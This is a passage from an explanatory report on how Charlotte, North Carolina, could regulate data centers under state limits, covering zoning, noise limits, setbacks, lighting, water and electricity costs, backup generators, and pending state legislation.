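The version of the rules most likely to survive a legal challenge would keep large data centers by right in the existing eight districts but require them to meet extra standards, such as a night-time noise limit. An owner could still build one if the standards were achievable. If the city instead created a "high-intensity data center" use and allowed it only in heavy industrial districts, a court would probably treat the change as removing a permitted use from the other districts.

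Applying the new category only to rezonings should be safe, but it would leave the by-right sites as they are.

The down-zoning law makes it hard for Charlotte to copy places with more experience with data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, now requires a special exception, a case-by-case approval, for data centers in most of its industrial districts, according to the Central Pines Regional Council. The same rule in Charlotte would end by-right approval and expose the city to a down-zoning claim. Prince William County, which borders Loudoun, uses an overlay district, an extra layer on the zoning map, to mark suitable areas. Charlotte could use an overlay to allow data centers in more places, but would have trouble using one to exclude them from other areas.

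Before approving a project, Mesa, Arizona, requires applicants to show that utilities have enough capacity and that the site suits its surroundings. Charlotte could ask for the same evidence when considering a rezoning, which the council is free to refuse.

Minneapolis has a similar problem with cooling equipment, since Minnesota's building code also prevents cities from writing their own rules for building systems. The city's planned zoning changes would limit the size of data centers, specify where they can be built and require them to report planned energy and water use (City of Minneapolis's *Data centers* page). The reporting rule would be the easiest of these for Charlotte to defend.

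Some owners are willing to give up the right to build a data center. At a zoning meeting on August 17, some of the conditions attached to commercial projects prohibited certain uses, including data centers, according to Govly's *City Zoning* (2026). An owner who wants shops or apartments loses little by agreeing to this. The council can therefore rule out data centers on some land one rezoning at a time, but an owner who hopes to sell to a data center developer has no reason to request such a rezoning.

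### Notices and meetings

Staff said the city can require developers to send notices or hold an informational meeting, which would give neighbors of a by-right project some warning before construction.

American Tower's notices about Hood Road went to property owners. A better notice rule would cover every nearby address, including rented homes, and require a sign on the site. It could also require each notice to include details such as the expected power use in megawatts.

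*Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues, 2026), which draws on roundtables and interviews with more than 150 people, including developers, utilities and opponents of data centers, recommends contacting residents early and often and estimating the resources a project will use. It also suggests limiting confidentiality agreements to competitively sensitive information. A developer may have good reason to withhold a tenant's name, but probably has less reason to withhold the noise forecast for the nearest house.

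Staff could reject an application if the developer skipped the meeting with residents, but residents would not have a veto. The meeting would be most useful before the developer finishes the plans, when moving the generators to the other side of a building would still cost little.

### How a noise limit works

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Two identical machines side by side are 3 decibels louder than one. Outdoors, the sound level from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles.

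A noise rule also has to specify where and how officers measure the sound. Under Mecklenburg County's noise ordinance for unincorporated areas, which the City of Charlotte hosts online, they measure at the nearest complainant's property line. Mechanical noise above 60 dB(A) at that line is probable cause for a violation in residential zones or within 300 feet of a home. The "A" means the meter adjusts for how well people hear different pitches.

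The comparable limit inside the city appears to be 70 dB(A), although the city may apply other limits to particular sources. If the 70 dB(A) limit applies, a machine could produce ten times as much sound energy at a neighbor's property line in Charlotte as in the county's unincorporated areas before reaching the limit. Seventy decibels is about as loud as a vacuum cleaner across a room, so the existing limit does little to protect people trying to sleep near a building that never shuts down.

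Much of Charlotte's noise enforcement is designed for bars and concerts. The city's *Noise Ordinances* page describes rules covering outdoor amplification and music at businesses. Under these rules, sound is a violation only if it exceeds the limit and a reasonable person would also find it unreasonably loud and disturbing to people in their homes, given the day and time.

The extra restrictions near schools, houses of worship and medical facilities also seem narrower than the staff's list suggests. They date from 2019, when the council banned amplified sound within 150 feet of those buildings, according to WFAE, or 200 feet, according to REBIC. Cooling fans are not amplified sound, so the restrictions probably give a hospital next to a data center no additional protection.

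### Why a legal hum can still keep people awake

People hear quiet low-pitched sounds poorly, and the A setting on a sound meter imitates this by subtracting about 26 decibels from a tone at 63 hertz, a deep hum, and about 16 from one at 125 hertz, close to the hum of an electrical transformer. An 80-decibel tone at 63 hertz therefore reads as 54 dB(A), well below even the county's limit.

The reading is a poor guide to what someone hears indoors at night. Walls and windows block high-pitched sound much better than low-pitched sound, so the hum is often what remains indoors. The hum is also continuous, and it stands out at night when traffic dies down.

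The C setting on the same meter subtracts less than one decibel at 63 hertz, so the tone would read about 79 dB(C). A city can catch a hum that passes the dB(A) limit by setting limits on both scales, as Raleigh has done. The City of Raleigh's *Online Survey for Sound at Commercial Establishments* (2025) reports that the city council amended the noise ordinance in October 2025, with limits that depend on the day, time and location. Hoodline's *Raleigh City Council Approves New Noise Ordinance to Balance City Soundscape* (2025) adds that the new rules distinguish dB(A) from dB(C) to deal with bass.

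Raleigh was mainly concerned with nightlife, but the bass from a club and the hum from large fans cover some of the same frequencies. Charlotte could use Raleigh's method but set its own limits, because neighbors can put up with more bass from a bar that closes at 2 a.m. than from equipment that runs all year.

Wind and distant traffic also produce a lot of low-frequency sound, so in a busy area the background alone might exceed a strict C-weighted limit. The city would need measurements from before construction to tell how much sound the data center had added.

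### What a noise mitigation plan could contain

Staff said the city can require a noise mitigation plan as part of an application. The city already requires similar plans from businesses that police label chronic noise producers. Those plans may restrict operating hours, set a schedule for review, and require the business to move or turn equipment, add soundproofing, and monitor its own noise.

Most of this would suit a data center. Its cooling cannot stop at night, but the operator could test backup generators on weekday afternoons. Designers could put cooling equipment on the side away from homes, choose larger fans that turn more slowly, or build a wall around the yard. The plan could also require noise measurements once the building is running.

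A data center developer would have to predict the noise before building anything, whereas a bar writes its plan after repeated violations. Planning for noise before construction is cheaper than adding walls and silencers later, but it depends on an accurate prediction.

The chronic noise label might help with data centers that are already open. In unusual cases, such as a business directly next to homes, the city can apply it even if the business has not exceeded a decibel limit, which fits the hum problem well. The council would probably have to extend the rule from music to machinery first, and builders might object. When the city revised the ordinance in 2019, REBIC argued that the label should depend on repeated violations, not complaints.

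### How far from homes

LaWana Mayfield asked how far data centers should be from existing and proposed homes. One distance is unlikely to work for every size of data center, partly because of noise. A 300 MW campus gives off about 100 times as much heat as a 3 MW edge site. If it used 100 times as many of the same cooling units, it would be about 20 decibels louder at a given distance, so the noise 2,000 feet from the campus would be roughly the same as the noise 200 feet from the edge site. This estimate is crude because a real campus spreads its equipment out and its buildings block some of the sound.

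Charlotte's existing setbacks apply to data centers as they do to other buildings. A larger setback for data centers would take up land, and small lots would lose the most. The figures below assume a square lot with homes on every side:

| Setback from each property line | Left to build on, 10-acre lot | Left to build on, 100-acre lot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 4.9 acres | 81.8 acres |
| 200 feet | 1.6 acres | 65.3 acres |
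| 500 feet | None | 27.1 acres |

A 500-foot rule would make a data center impossible on the smaller lot, and the owner would have a good argument that the city had removed a permitted use. The larger lot might still fit a two-story campus with the floor area the staff's list gives for PowerHouse, since its buildings would cover about 14 acres. The rule could therefore count as down-zoning on one property and as an ordinary design standard on another. It would also block small edge sites while allowing large campuses, the opposite of what most residents asked for.

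The city could reduce this risk by measuring the distance from cooling units and generators instead of from the whole building. It could also let developers build closer if they show that noise at the nearest home would stay within a set limit. The required distance would then protect neighbors by default when nobody has done a careful study.

Protecting "proposed" homes is harder than protecting existing ones. An approved housing plan shows where the houses will go, but vacant land with residential zoning may stay empty for decades. If any pending application counted, a neighbor could file one just to block a data center. The rule would need a cutoff date, such as the day the data center developer applied. The city would also have to decide what happens when someone builds houses beside a data center that had no neighbors when it opened.

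### Lighting and what happens after a data center closes

Light pollution and decommissioning were both among the concerns that speakers raised at the May hearing, according to the City of Charlotte.

Data centers typically keep security lights on all night. The city already limits brightness and requires shielding against glare. Staff are considering stricter limits on light that shines upward, light that crosses the property line (trespass), and color temperature (how blue or warm a lamp looks). Bluish light brightens the night sky more because it scatters more in the air. A developer can meet such limits by choosing different lamps and aiming them down, without giving up floor area. Lighting is probably the easiest subject on the staff's list to settle and the least likely to lead to a lawsuit.

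Decommissioning means closing a site and clearing it of equipment. A large data center contains batteries, coolant, transformers and tanks of diesel fuel, and its windowless halls are hard to convert into offices or apartments. Staff list no existing requirement for a closure plan but say the city can ask for one with an application.

A plan would help only if somebody could pay to carry it out. The company that wrote it might be bankrupt by the time the building closes, and the next owner might not want to follow it. The city could ask for a bond or another financial guarantee, if state law allows it, but the staff's list does not include that option. The cost estimate would also need regular updates, because the building would have a useful life of several decades.

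### Outside reviewers and continuing checks

Staff expect to need outside help to review almost every plan they might require, including those for noise, lighting and decommissioning. Zoning staff can measure a setback on a drawing, but a noise forecast could be too low if it rests on optimistic assumptions. To judge one, they would have to know whether the developer's consultant used realistic figures for the fans and assumed that all of them were running.

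The city would have to decide who pays for the review and who chooses the reviewer. Charging the applicant a fee seems fair, but the city should choose the reviewer, since one chosen by the developer would have a reason to be lenient. Reviewers would also need a written standard to apply.

Data centers can get louder after they open because tenants arrive over several years. A building with half its cooling units running is about 3 decibels quieter than it will be with all of them running, so it could pass a noise test on opening day and later break the limit. This is a good reason for the continuing compliance reports that staff said the city needs to consider. Reports from the operator would cost little to collect, but the city would have to verify some of them with its own measurements.

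Staff also said that enforcement should match the impact of what the city is trying to prevent. Current penalties fall far short of that. Police can issue a $100 fine for a noise violation, and a chronic noise producer that ignores its plan faces $1,000 in civil penalties, court action and a ban on outdoor music for up to 18 months. The music ban wouldn't affect a data center. Even if the city could collect $1,000 every day, it would receive $365,000 a year, less than 0.03% of the $1.5 billion that the developer Robert Combs expects one such property to be worth. A court order to fix the equipment would matter much more to the operator.

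### One application under two sets of rules

The table compares two applications to build a 300 MW campus next to a neighborhood. The first is filed after the moratorium ends with no new rules, in a district that allows data centers by right. The second is filed after the city has adopted every zoning, noise, lighting and decommissioning rule that staff said in August it can adopt.

| Stage | Current rules | With the options staff say the city can adopt |
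|---|---|---|
| Before applying | No required meeting with neighbors | Notices or an informational meeting |
| Application | Plans that meet the rules for setbacks, height, landscaping, screening, trees and lighting | The same, plus a noise mitigation plan, a lighting study and a decommissioning plan |
| Review | City staff | City staff, probably with outside specialists |
| Council vote | None | None |
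| Noise after opening | Existing limits | Updated limits, and a plan to check the building against |
| Maximum size | No data center limit on power | No data center limit on power |

The developer's study predicts 58 dB(A) and 78 dB(C) at the nearest home's property line. Under the current rules, the campus would meet the 70 dB(A) limit, and nobody would have to produce the study. Under the new rules, neighbors could learn about the hum before construction but could not stop it unless the city also changed the limit.

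If the updated ordinance included a limit of 70 dB(C), the developer would have to cut the low-frequency sound by 8 decibels, either by removing about 84% of its energy or by moving the equipment roughly two and a half times as far from the house. Quieter fans and a barrier might achieve part of the reduction, although ordinary walls block little low-frequency sound. The developer could still build all 300 MW on the same land.

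## Water, electricity and air rules, and the state bills they depend on

A 300 MW campus needs water, electricity and backup generators as well as land. Charlotte has the most control over water, because it owns the utility. In its August slides, the City of Charlotte sorted its options for all three subjects as it had for zoning and noise. Only the first column describes rules or programs already in place:

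| Subject | Already does | Can do | Still evaluating | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Studies the impact of large users; charges developers for upgrades; regulates wastewater and stormwater | Require a water conservation plan | Ongoing reports of water use | Require particular cooling systems |
| Energy | Rewards certified green buildings | Require an energy conservation plan; lobby the state | Measures in a state bill, SB 730 | Require particular cooling systems |
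| Air | Relies on county air permits | Require an air quality impact assessment | Limiting fossil-fuel systems to emergencies and testing | Change air standards without state or federal authorization |

### How much water one campus needs

The campus near University Place could use 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer, which Turner reported is about as much as 4,000 homes use. The figure is a forecast for hot days once the campus is running. Axios reported it as the site's current use, but the developer, American Real Estate Partners, does not expect to finish the first of five buildings until April 2027.

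Charlotte Water pumps an average of 124.55 million gallons of drinking water a day, so the campus at its peak would add just under 1%. Bisnow cites a Brookings Institution figure of up to 5 million gallons a day for large data centers, or 4% of Charlotte's average.

Average water use does not show how much capacity is left on the hottest days, when residents water their lawns and evaporative cooling uses the most water. The city's three treatment plants might easily supply one such campus on those days, but several campuses could force the utility to add capacity.

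The state also limits how much water Charlotte can move between river basins. Charlotte Water draws from two lakes on the Catawba River, and some of that water ends up in the Rocky River basin to the east. A 2002 state certificate caps this transfer at 33 million gallons a day. The campus is near UNC Charlotte, which is in the area served by the Mallard Creek wastewater plant, according to the Institute for Sustainable Infrastructure's *A Stronger Water Future for a Growing Charlotte* (2026). Mallard Creek flows toward the Rocky River, so the campus's water would probably count toward the cap, including whatever evaporates, because none of it would return to the Catawba. At its peak, the campus would use 3.6% of the cap, almost four times its share of average pumping.

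Drought is a separate problem that developers can't solve by paying for bigger pipes. Brandon Jones, the Catawba Riverkeeper, warned at the May hearing that data centers could make the region less able to respond to drought. Homeowners can stop watering their lawns during a shortage, but a data center that uses evaporation to cool its servers can't cut back as easily because the servers keep producing heat.

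### What Charlotte Water reviews and charges for

Charlotte Water studies the impact of all large water users, including factories. For a data center, the study has to cover the site's highest daily demand, whether nearby mains can deliver it, and how much water will return as sewage. According to Govly (2026), staff told the task force in August about a "capacity assurance program", which presumably checks that the system has room for a new user.

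The city then recovers the cost of building and operating upgrades and of treating each gallon. If a campus needs a larger main, its developer pays for it rather than other customers.

These charges may work less well for seasonal demand. A campus with evaporative cooling might use 1.2 million gallons on a July day and very little in January, but the utility has to keep the July capacity available all year. Per-gallon charges would bring in little money in winter. A fee based on the site's highest daily use, or a minimum annual bill, would cover more of that cost, but neither is in the August slides.

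Wastewater needs a separate check. Minerals build up in cooling water as some of it evaporates, so operators regularly drain part of it and add fresh water. They drain roughly half of the water if it passes through the system twice, and roughly a fifth if it passes through five times. For the University City campus, that would be 240,000 to 600,000 gallons on a peak day, or 2% to 5% of the 13.1 million gallons a day that the Mallard Creek plant is permitted to treat.

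### Conservation plans, usage reports and capacity checks

Staff said the city can require a water conservation plan with a zoning application. The most useful plan would state the maximum daily use, the source of the water and what the operator will do in a drought. It could also commit the operator to cooling with reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater, as some data centers do. This would reduce the demand for drinking water, but the site would need its own pipe from a treatment plant, and the water that evaporated still wouldn't return to a river.

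A plan has little effect unless someone compares it with what happens after the building opens. Charlotte Water's meters will measure total use, but an operator's report could separate cooling from other uses and show how use changes with the weather. The city could also require operators to publish the figures as a condition of approval. Otherwise residents may never see them, because state public records law does not cover customers' water use. In August, staff had not decided whether to require these reports.

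A capacity check is most useful early, because if the utility finds a shortage after the council approves a rezoning, the developer may already have a right to build. For a by-right project, a shortage would probably not be grounds for rejecting the zoning application, but it could delay the water connection until the developer paid for an upgrade.

### How the city can study cooling standards it cannot impose

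The building code bars the city from choosing a site's cooling equipment. As of late September, city staff still planned to research cooling standards, according to WSOC-TV, and those standards could include a limit on how many gallons a site uses per day. At 0.30 liters per kilowatt-hour, which NAIOP Charlotte calls a leading standard, a 300 MW campus running at full power would use about 570,000 gallons a day. A limit slightly above that would leave developers a choice of designs, but a limit of 20,000 gallons would effectively require dry cooling, and a developer could argue that it was in effect a rule about equipment.

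A developer can also volunteer for a particular system during a rezoning, as American Tower did on Hood Road.

The state could also require closed-loop cooling itself. SB 730 would do so for the largest sites, which is why staff listed closed-loop cooling as "under evaluation". If the bill passed, the city would not need the authority it lacks under the building code. This may be the best explanation for the apparent contradiction in the staff's list, though their September research could have covered all of these approaches.

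### How Duke Energy's costs reach household bills

The North Carolina Utilities Commission approves Duke Energy's rates. When Duke builds a power plant, it asks the commission to let it recover the cost from customers, along with a return on the investment. The commission decides which costs are reasonable and how to divide them among households, businesses and industry. A state agency called the Public Staff represents customers in these cases. The city can ask to take part but has no vote.

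Duke argues that data centers will help other customers by sharing the cost of the system. It told Axios that growth would over time mean "lower costs than customers would otherwise face". Under that claim, bills could still rise, but by less than they would without data centers. Duke put data centers at less than 1% of its peak demand in May but expects them to make up about 10% of its electricity sales by 2030.

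A simplified example shows when Duke would be right. A utility spends $100 to supply 100 units of electricity, so each unit costs $1. Data centers then buy another 10 units:

| What happens | Total cost | Units sold | Average cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centers | $100 | 100 | $1.00 |
| Serving them costs $5 | $105 | 110 | $0.95 |
| Serving them costs $20 | $120 | 110 | $1.09 |
| The utility spends $20, but they buy only 4 units | $120 | 104 | $1.15 |

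Growth lowers the average cost of electricity if new supply costs less per unit than the old. That is likely while existing plants have spare capacity, and less likely once Duke has to build expensive new ones. Data centers help Duke's case because they also run at night, when plants would otherwise sit partly idle.

The last row describes the biggest risk for households. Utilities start building power plants years before a data center opens, and the developer may cancel or use less power than it requested. Other customers could then pay for plants that nobody needed.

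Critics point to North Carolina's recent rate increases, which Inside Climate News' *A New N.C. Ratepayer Bill Puts the Brakes on Data Centers* attributes largely to fuel prices and the construction of fossil-fuel infrastructure. Data centers account for under 1% of peak demand, so they can't have contributed much to those increases so far. But if Duke builds more gas plants to meet their new demand, it will add to both fuel and construction costs.

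The averages also don't account for how the commission divides the bill. Even in the $20 case, households would pay nothing extra if data centers covered the full $20. The dispute is about both what new plants cost and who pays for them, and Charlotte doesn't decide either one.

### What an energy plan could achieve

The city can ask for an energy conservation plan with a zoning application. Neighbors and officials would then know how many megawatts a project needs before anyone approves it. American Tower did not give residents that figure for its Hood Road site. The plan could also describe the building's efficiency, any solar panels or batteries, and whether the operator would reduce demand when the grid is under strain.

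Efficiency may save less power than the plan suggests. Suppose a campus draws 300 MW and uses 1.4 watts for every watt that reaches its computers. Cutting that to 1.2 watts would save about 43 MW, more than 14 times what the Hood Road project needs. But the operator would probably use the spare capacity for more servers, so the campus would still draw 300 MW.

Electricity is one of data center operators' largest expenses, so they already have a good reason to save it. They have less reason to cut their use during the few hours when demand on Duke's system is highest, unless their contract rewards them for it. A plan to reduce use in those hours could help other customers more than a general promise to be efficient, though the city would struggle to enforce it without Duke's cooperation.

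### Backup generators and county air permits

Most large data centers keep diesel generators for power outages. Staff's August slides list two pollutants from fossil-fuel generation: nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and PM2.5, particles small enough to get deep into the lungs. Operators need an air permit from Mecklenburg County, which applies state and federal standards.

The number of generators matters as much as how often each one runs. A 300 MW campus with 3 MW generators would need at least 100 of them. Testing each for half an hour a month would add up to at least 600 engine-hours a year. An air quality impact assessment, which staff said the city can require, could estimate the effect on nearby homes. The operator might then agree to spread the tests out and avoid days when the air is already bad.

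Staff are also evaluating a rule that would allow fossil-fuel systems only for emergencies or testing. The rule would have little effect on a data center that runs on Duke power and keeps diesel generators only for backup. It would mainly stop developers from running a gas plant on site, either during the two to three years they wait for a grid connection or in place of one. A generator that powers a site continuously runs 8,760 hours a year, compared with six hours for one that runs only for half-hour monthly tests.

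The city would have to define "emergency." A power outage clearly counts, but a hot afternoon when Duke asks large customers to use less power is harder to classify. Operators who could not run their generators then might refuse to cut their demand on the grid. Running them, however, would expose neighbors to diesel exhaust in weather that already tends to produce smog.

The legal basis is also uncertain because the city cannot set its own air standards. A zoning rule might be safer if it treated an on-site power plant as a separate land use instead of limiting its exhaust. That could still lead to a down-zoning dispute wherever the existing code allows such a plant.

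### The state measures

By June 1, staff had counted at least nine state bills on data centers, according to the City of Charlotte. These five measures would affect the city's choices most:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 730, Ratepayer Protection Act | House passed it June 3; apparently not law | Noise studies, limits on evaporative cooling and new power contracts for sites of 100 MW or more |
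| SB 257, state budget | Law since July 7 | Ends the sales tax exemption on data center electricity |
| HB 1189, Datacenter Transparency Act | Sent to House rules committee May 5; apparently not law | Two-year statewide moratorium on sites of 100 MW or more |
| HB 1063, Ratepayer and Resource Protection Act | Apparently not law | Makes sites of 40 MW or more pay the full cost of their infrastructure |
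| HB 24, Restore Down-Zoning Authority | Sent to House rules committee May 2025; apparently not law | Repeals the 2024 owner-consent rule |

### SB 730

Wagner (2026), in *NC House passes data center regulation, pro-nuclear power bill*, calls SB 730 the state's most sweeping attempt so far to regulate data centers. The House passed it 69–44, with two Democrats joining Republicans, according to Skibell (2026), in *Stringent data center bill clears North Carolina state House*. The Senate, where the bill started, has to agree to the House's changes before the bill can go to the governor. City staff listed it as proposed on August 3, and in late October Charlotte's council was still waiting for the state to act.

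The North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) covers data centers with a peak monthly demand of at least 100 MW. It counts a campus as one facility, so a developer could not avoid the rules by dividing it into smaller buildings. Of the four projects on Charlotte's June list, only the two hyperscale campuses are large enough.

Before approving a new site, a local government would have to obtain a study of the noise at homes and schools within 500 feet of the site's boundary. The city could also ask for studies of water, air quality, heat, parks and several other subjects. The requirement would apply to building permits as well as rezonings, so it would cover projects allowed by right, without a rezoning.

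The bill would give Charlotte better information but not much more power to refuse a project. The city would compare the noise study with its own ordinance, so a weak local limit would make the study less useful. Five hundred feet is also a short distance for a large campus, since the noise would be only about 6 decibels lower at 1,000 feet. By its terms, the bill does not limit existing local zoning authority, but it also doesn't restore the authority that cities lost in 2024.

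SB 730 would go further on cooling by requiring developers to attest that their sites will use a closed-loop or liquid cooling system that minimizes water use. The state Department of Environmental Quality would write water standards that ban evaporation as "a primary method of heat rejection". That wording might allow a hybrid system that uses dry cooling for most of the year and evaporates water only in the hottest weeks, when Charlotte has the least water to spare. The city would still have a reason to set its own limit on daily use.

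The water standards would not apply to sites that already have local approval when the standards take effect. That probably exempts the Moores Chapel campus and the University City campus, the source of the 1.2 million gallon estimate.

The bill would also let a site with an existing approval add less than 100 MW without a new noise study. A developer could apparently build 90 MW, which is below the threshold, and add another 90 MW later without ever doing the study.

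For electricity, SB 730 would require each large data center to sign a contract with its utility that protects other customers from the cost of serving it. The contract would need a minimum bill, a term long enough for the utility to recover its added costs, and protections if the data center defaulted or left early. These terms address the last row of the example above, in which the utility builds for demand that never arrives. The utility would also have to report how much power each data center contracted for and how much it used.

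WFAE's *NC House advances bill addressing data center development, mandating new nuclear plant* (2026) quotes Representative Matthew Winslow, one of the bill's authors, as saying it would make data centers "pay their fair share". CleanAIRE NC's *Senate Bill 730 Could Raise Costs for Customers and Weaken Oversight* (2026) argues that households would still pay for massive grid upgrades. CleanAIRE NC's executive director, Jeff Robbins, was on the focus group that Charlotte's staff convened in July.

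CleanAIRE NC's criticism is too broad as a description of the contracts, which are meant to prevent the problem it describes. But the contract requirements would apply only to agreements signed after the bill became law, which probably leaves out much of the 5 gigawatts already under construction in Duke's area. It may also be hard to determine how much of a new power plant's cost one data center caused, though the minimum bill is easier to calculate for a substation that serves a single campus.

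Another part of the bill could raise costs for everyone. It would bar the Utilities Commission from letting Duke retire a large coal or gas plant until the commission had approved construction of a nuclear facility of at least 1,000 MW. Supporters see this as a way to keep the grid reliable. Opponents worry it would keep coal plants open longer, although Duke had already suggested running its Belews Creek coal and gas plant until the end of 2040, according to Wagner's article.

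The energy provisions may decide whether the data center rules become law. According to E&E News' *North Carolina Legislature tests governor with data center bill*, the data center provisions match measures Governor Josh Stein had urged his energy task force to consider, but his office was still working out what the other parts would do. If Stein vetoed the bill, the House would need three-fifths of the members voting to override him. The bill received 69 House votes in June, 61% of those cast and barely above that threshold.

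SB 730 would also prohibit local incentives and eminent domain for sites of this size, and restrict ownership by people and companies from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Under the incentive ban, Charlotte could not, for example, offer a large data center an economic development grant to use reclaimed water.

A rival bill, HB 1063, would cover more sites than SB 730. Smoky Mountain News puts its thresholds at 40 MW or more of peak demand, or more than a billion liters of water a year, an average of about 720,000 gallons a day. HB 1063 would cover a 60 MW colocation building that SB 730 would miss, but not the 12 MW building in Uptown.

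### The new tax on data center electricity

Only one of the five measures has become law. The North Carolina Governor's Office (2026) announced on July 7 that Stein had signed a budget that "eliminates tax exemptions for data centers' electricity use". The sales and use tax applies to billing periods that start on or after August 6, according to the North Carolina Department of Revenue's *Important Notice* (2026). EY's *North Carolina repeals sales and use tax exemption for electricity* (2026) gives the statewide rate as 7%.

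A 300 MW campus running at full power all year would use about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $184 million and the tax would add almost $13 million. WFAE's *NC budget framework would roll back data centers' tax exemption* (2026) reports a state estimate of $20 million a year from all existing data centers, which could rise to about $160 million if developers build every potential project.

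Data centers keep their larger tax breaks. Those that invest at least $75 million and meet rules on wages and health insurance still pay no sales tax on servers, cooling equipment or construction materials. The state estimates that the exemption for construction materials alone could be worth $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion. Carolina Journal reported that Stein had wanted to phase out all the exemptions. Senate leader Phil Berger said ending only one of them in the budget deal was "what we were able to agree to."

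The industry argues that the exemptions affect where companies build. If so, the new tax might slightly reduce demand for sites in Charlotte. But because it applies statewide, it gives developers no reason to choose another North Carolina city.

The repeal gives Charlotte no new power over data centers, and it does not lower household bills, because the tax revenue goes to governments rather than Duke's other customers. The city's share of that revenue depends on a companion law that, according to EY, changed the formula for sharing electricity tax with cities. The tax also makes dry cooling more expensive relative to evaporative cooling, which uses less electricity but more water. At 7% the effect is probably small, but it works against the city's interest in saving water.

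Operators now have to report the tax they pay to the state each quarter, with the first report due on October 30. Dividing that figure by 0.07 would give an estimate of a site's electricity spending. Charlotte may not be able to see the figure, since tax records are usually confidential.

### The proposed two-year statewide moratorium

HB 1189, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Datacenter Transparency Act* (2026), would stop state agencies and local governments from issuing permits or approvals to site data centers designed to draw 100 MW or more. The pause would run from August 1, 2026, to August 1, 2028. The bill would also fund a university study of data centers' effects on the grid, water, air, noise and property values. As of late August, the bill had not moved since May 5, according to the UNC School of Government's *Datacenter Transparency Act* (2026).

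Supporters are still campaigning. On October 13, four groups, including Yadkin Riverkeeper and a campaign against a data center in Rural Hall, demanded a two-year moratorium on hyperscale sites (Moody, 2026, *Environmental, political advocates call for data center moratorium in NC*). Legislators would have to change the proposed start date, which has already passed.

The statewide pause in HB 1189 could affect projects that Charlotte's moratorium cannot, because state law exempts approved projects from city moratoriums and the bill has no similar list of exemptions. If a later building at the University City campus still needed a permit, its developer might have to argue that a building permit for an approved site is not an approval for "siting". The bill does not define "siting", and a court might well agree with the developer.

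It would also let Charlotte end its own pause sooner. With the largest sites on hold until August 2028, the council could write rules for small and medium data centers first and let American Tower's application proceed. The city would have more time to work on hyperscale campuses, but it would not get the state's findings until December 1, 2027, six weeks after Charlotte's moratorium ends.

### What could pass before October 2027

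Sponsors will have to refile any bill that does not pass before the new General Assembly convenes in January 2027, nine months before Charlotte's moratorium expires. SB 730 would need new dates in any case, because its deadline for the Department of Environmental Quality to adopt water rules was September 1, 2026.

Repealing the down-zoning law would change Charlotte's options the most, because the council could then end by-right approval for large data centers. Staff told the council in June that legislators might consider changing the law in 2026, but still listed it as current law in their August slides.

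The timing of a repeal may matter as much as whether it happens. Charlotte probably needs a draft by about August 10, 2027, to leave time for public review and a vote. If the legislature repealed the law in March, staff would have about five months to rewrite the zoning districts. If it did so in July, they would have only weeks, unless they had already prepared a second version.

Charlotte could more easily accommodate SB 730 late in the process, because the city could adopt its own noise limits and water reporting rules, then add the state's noise study and cooling requirements for sites of 100 MW or more. The bill also calls for a study, due on May 1, 2027, of how to keep large users from raising other customers' rates, including whether those users should generate some of their own power. If the legislature later required them to do so and operators chose natural gas, their generation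 would conflict with a Charlotte rule that allowed fossil-fuel systems only for emergencies and testing.

The city can also lobby for the powers it wants. One option staff listed is to make data center regulation a priority on Charlotte's legislative agenda. A change limited to large data centers might be easier to pass than a full repeal of the consent rule, because homeowners and most businesses would keep the rule's protection.
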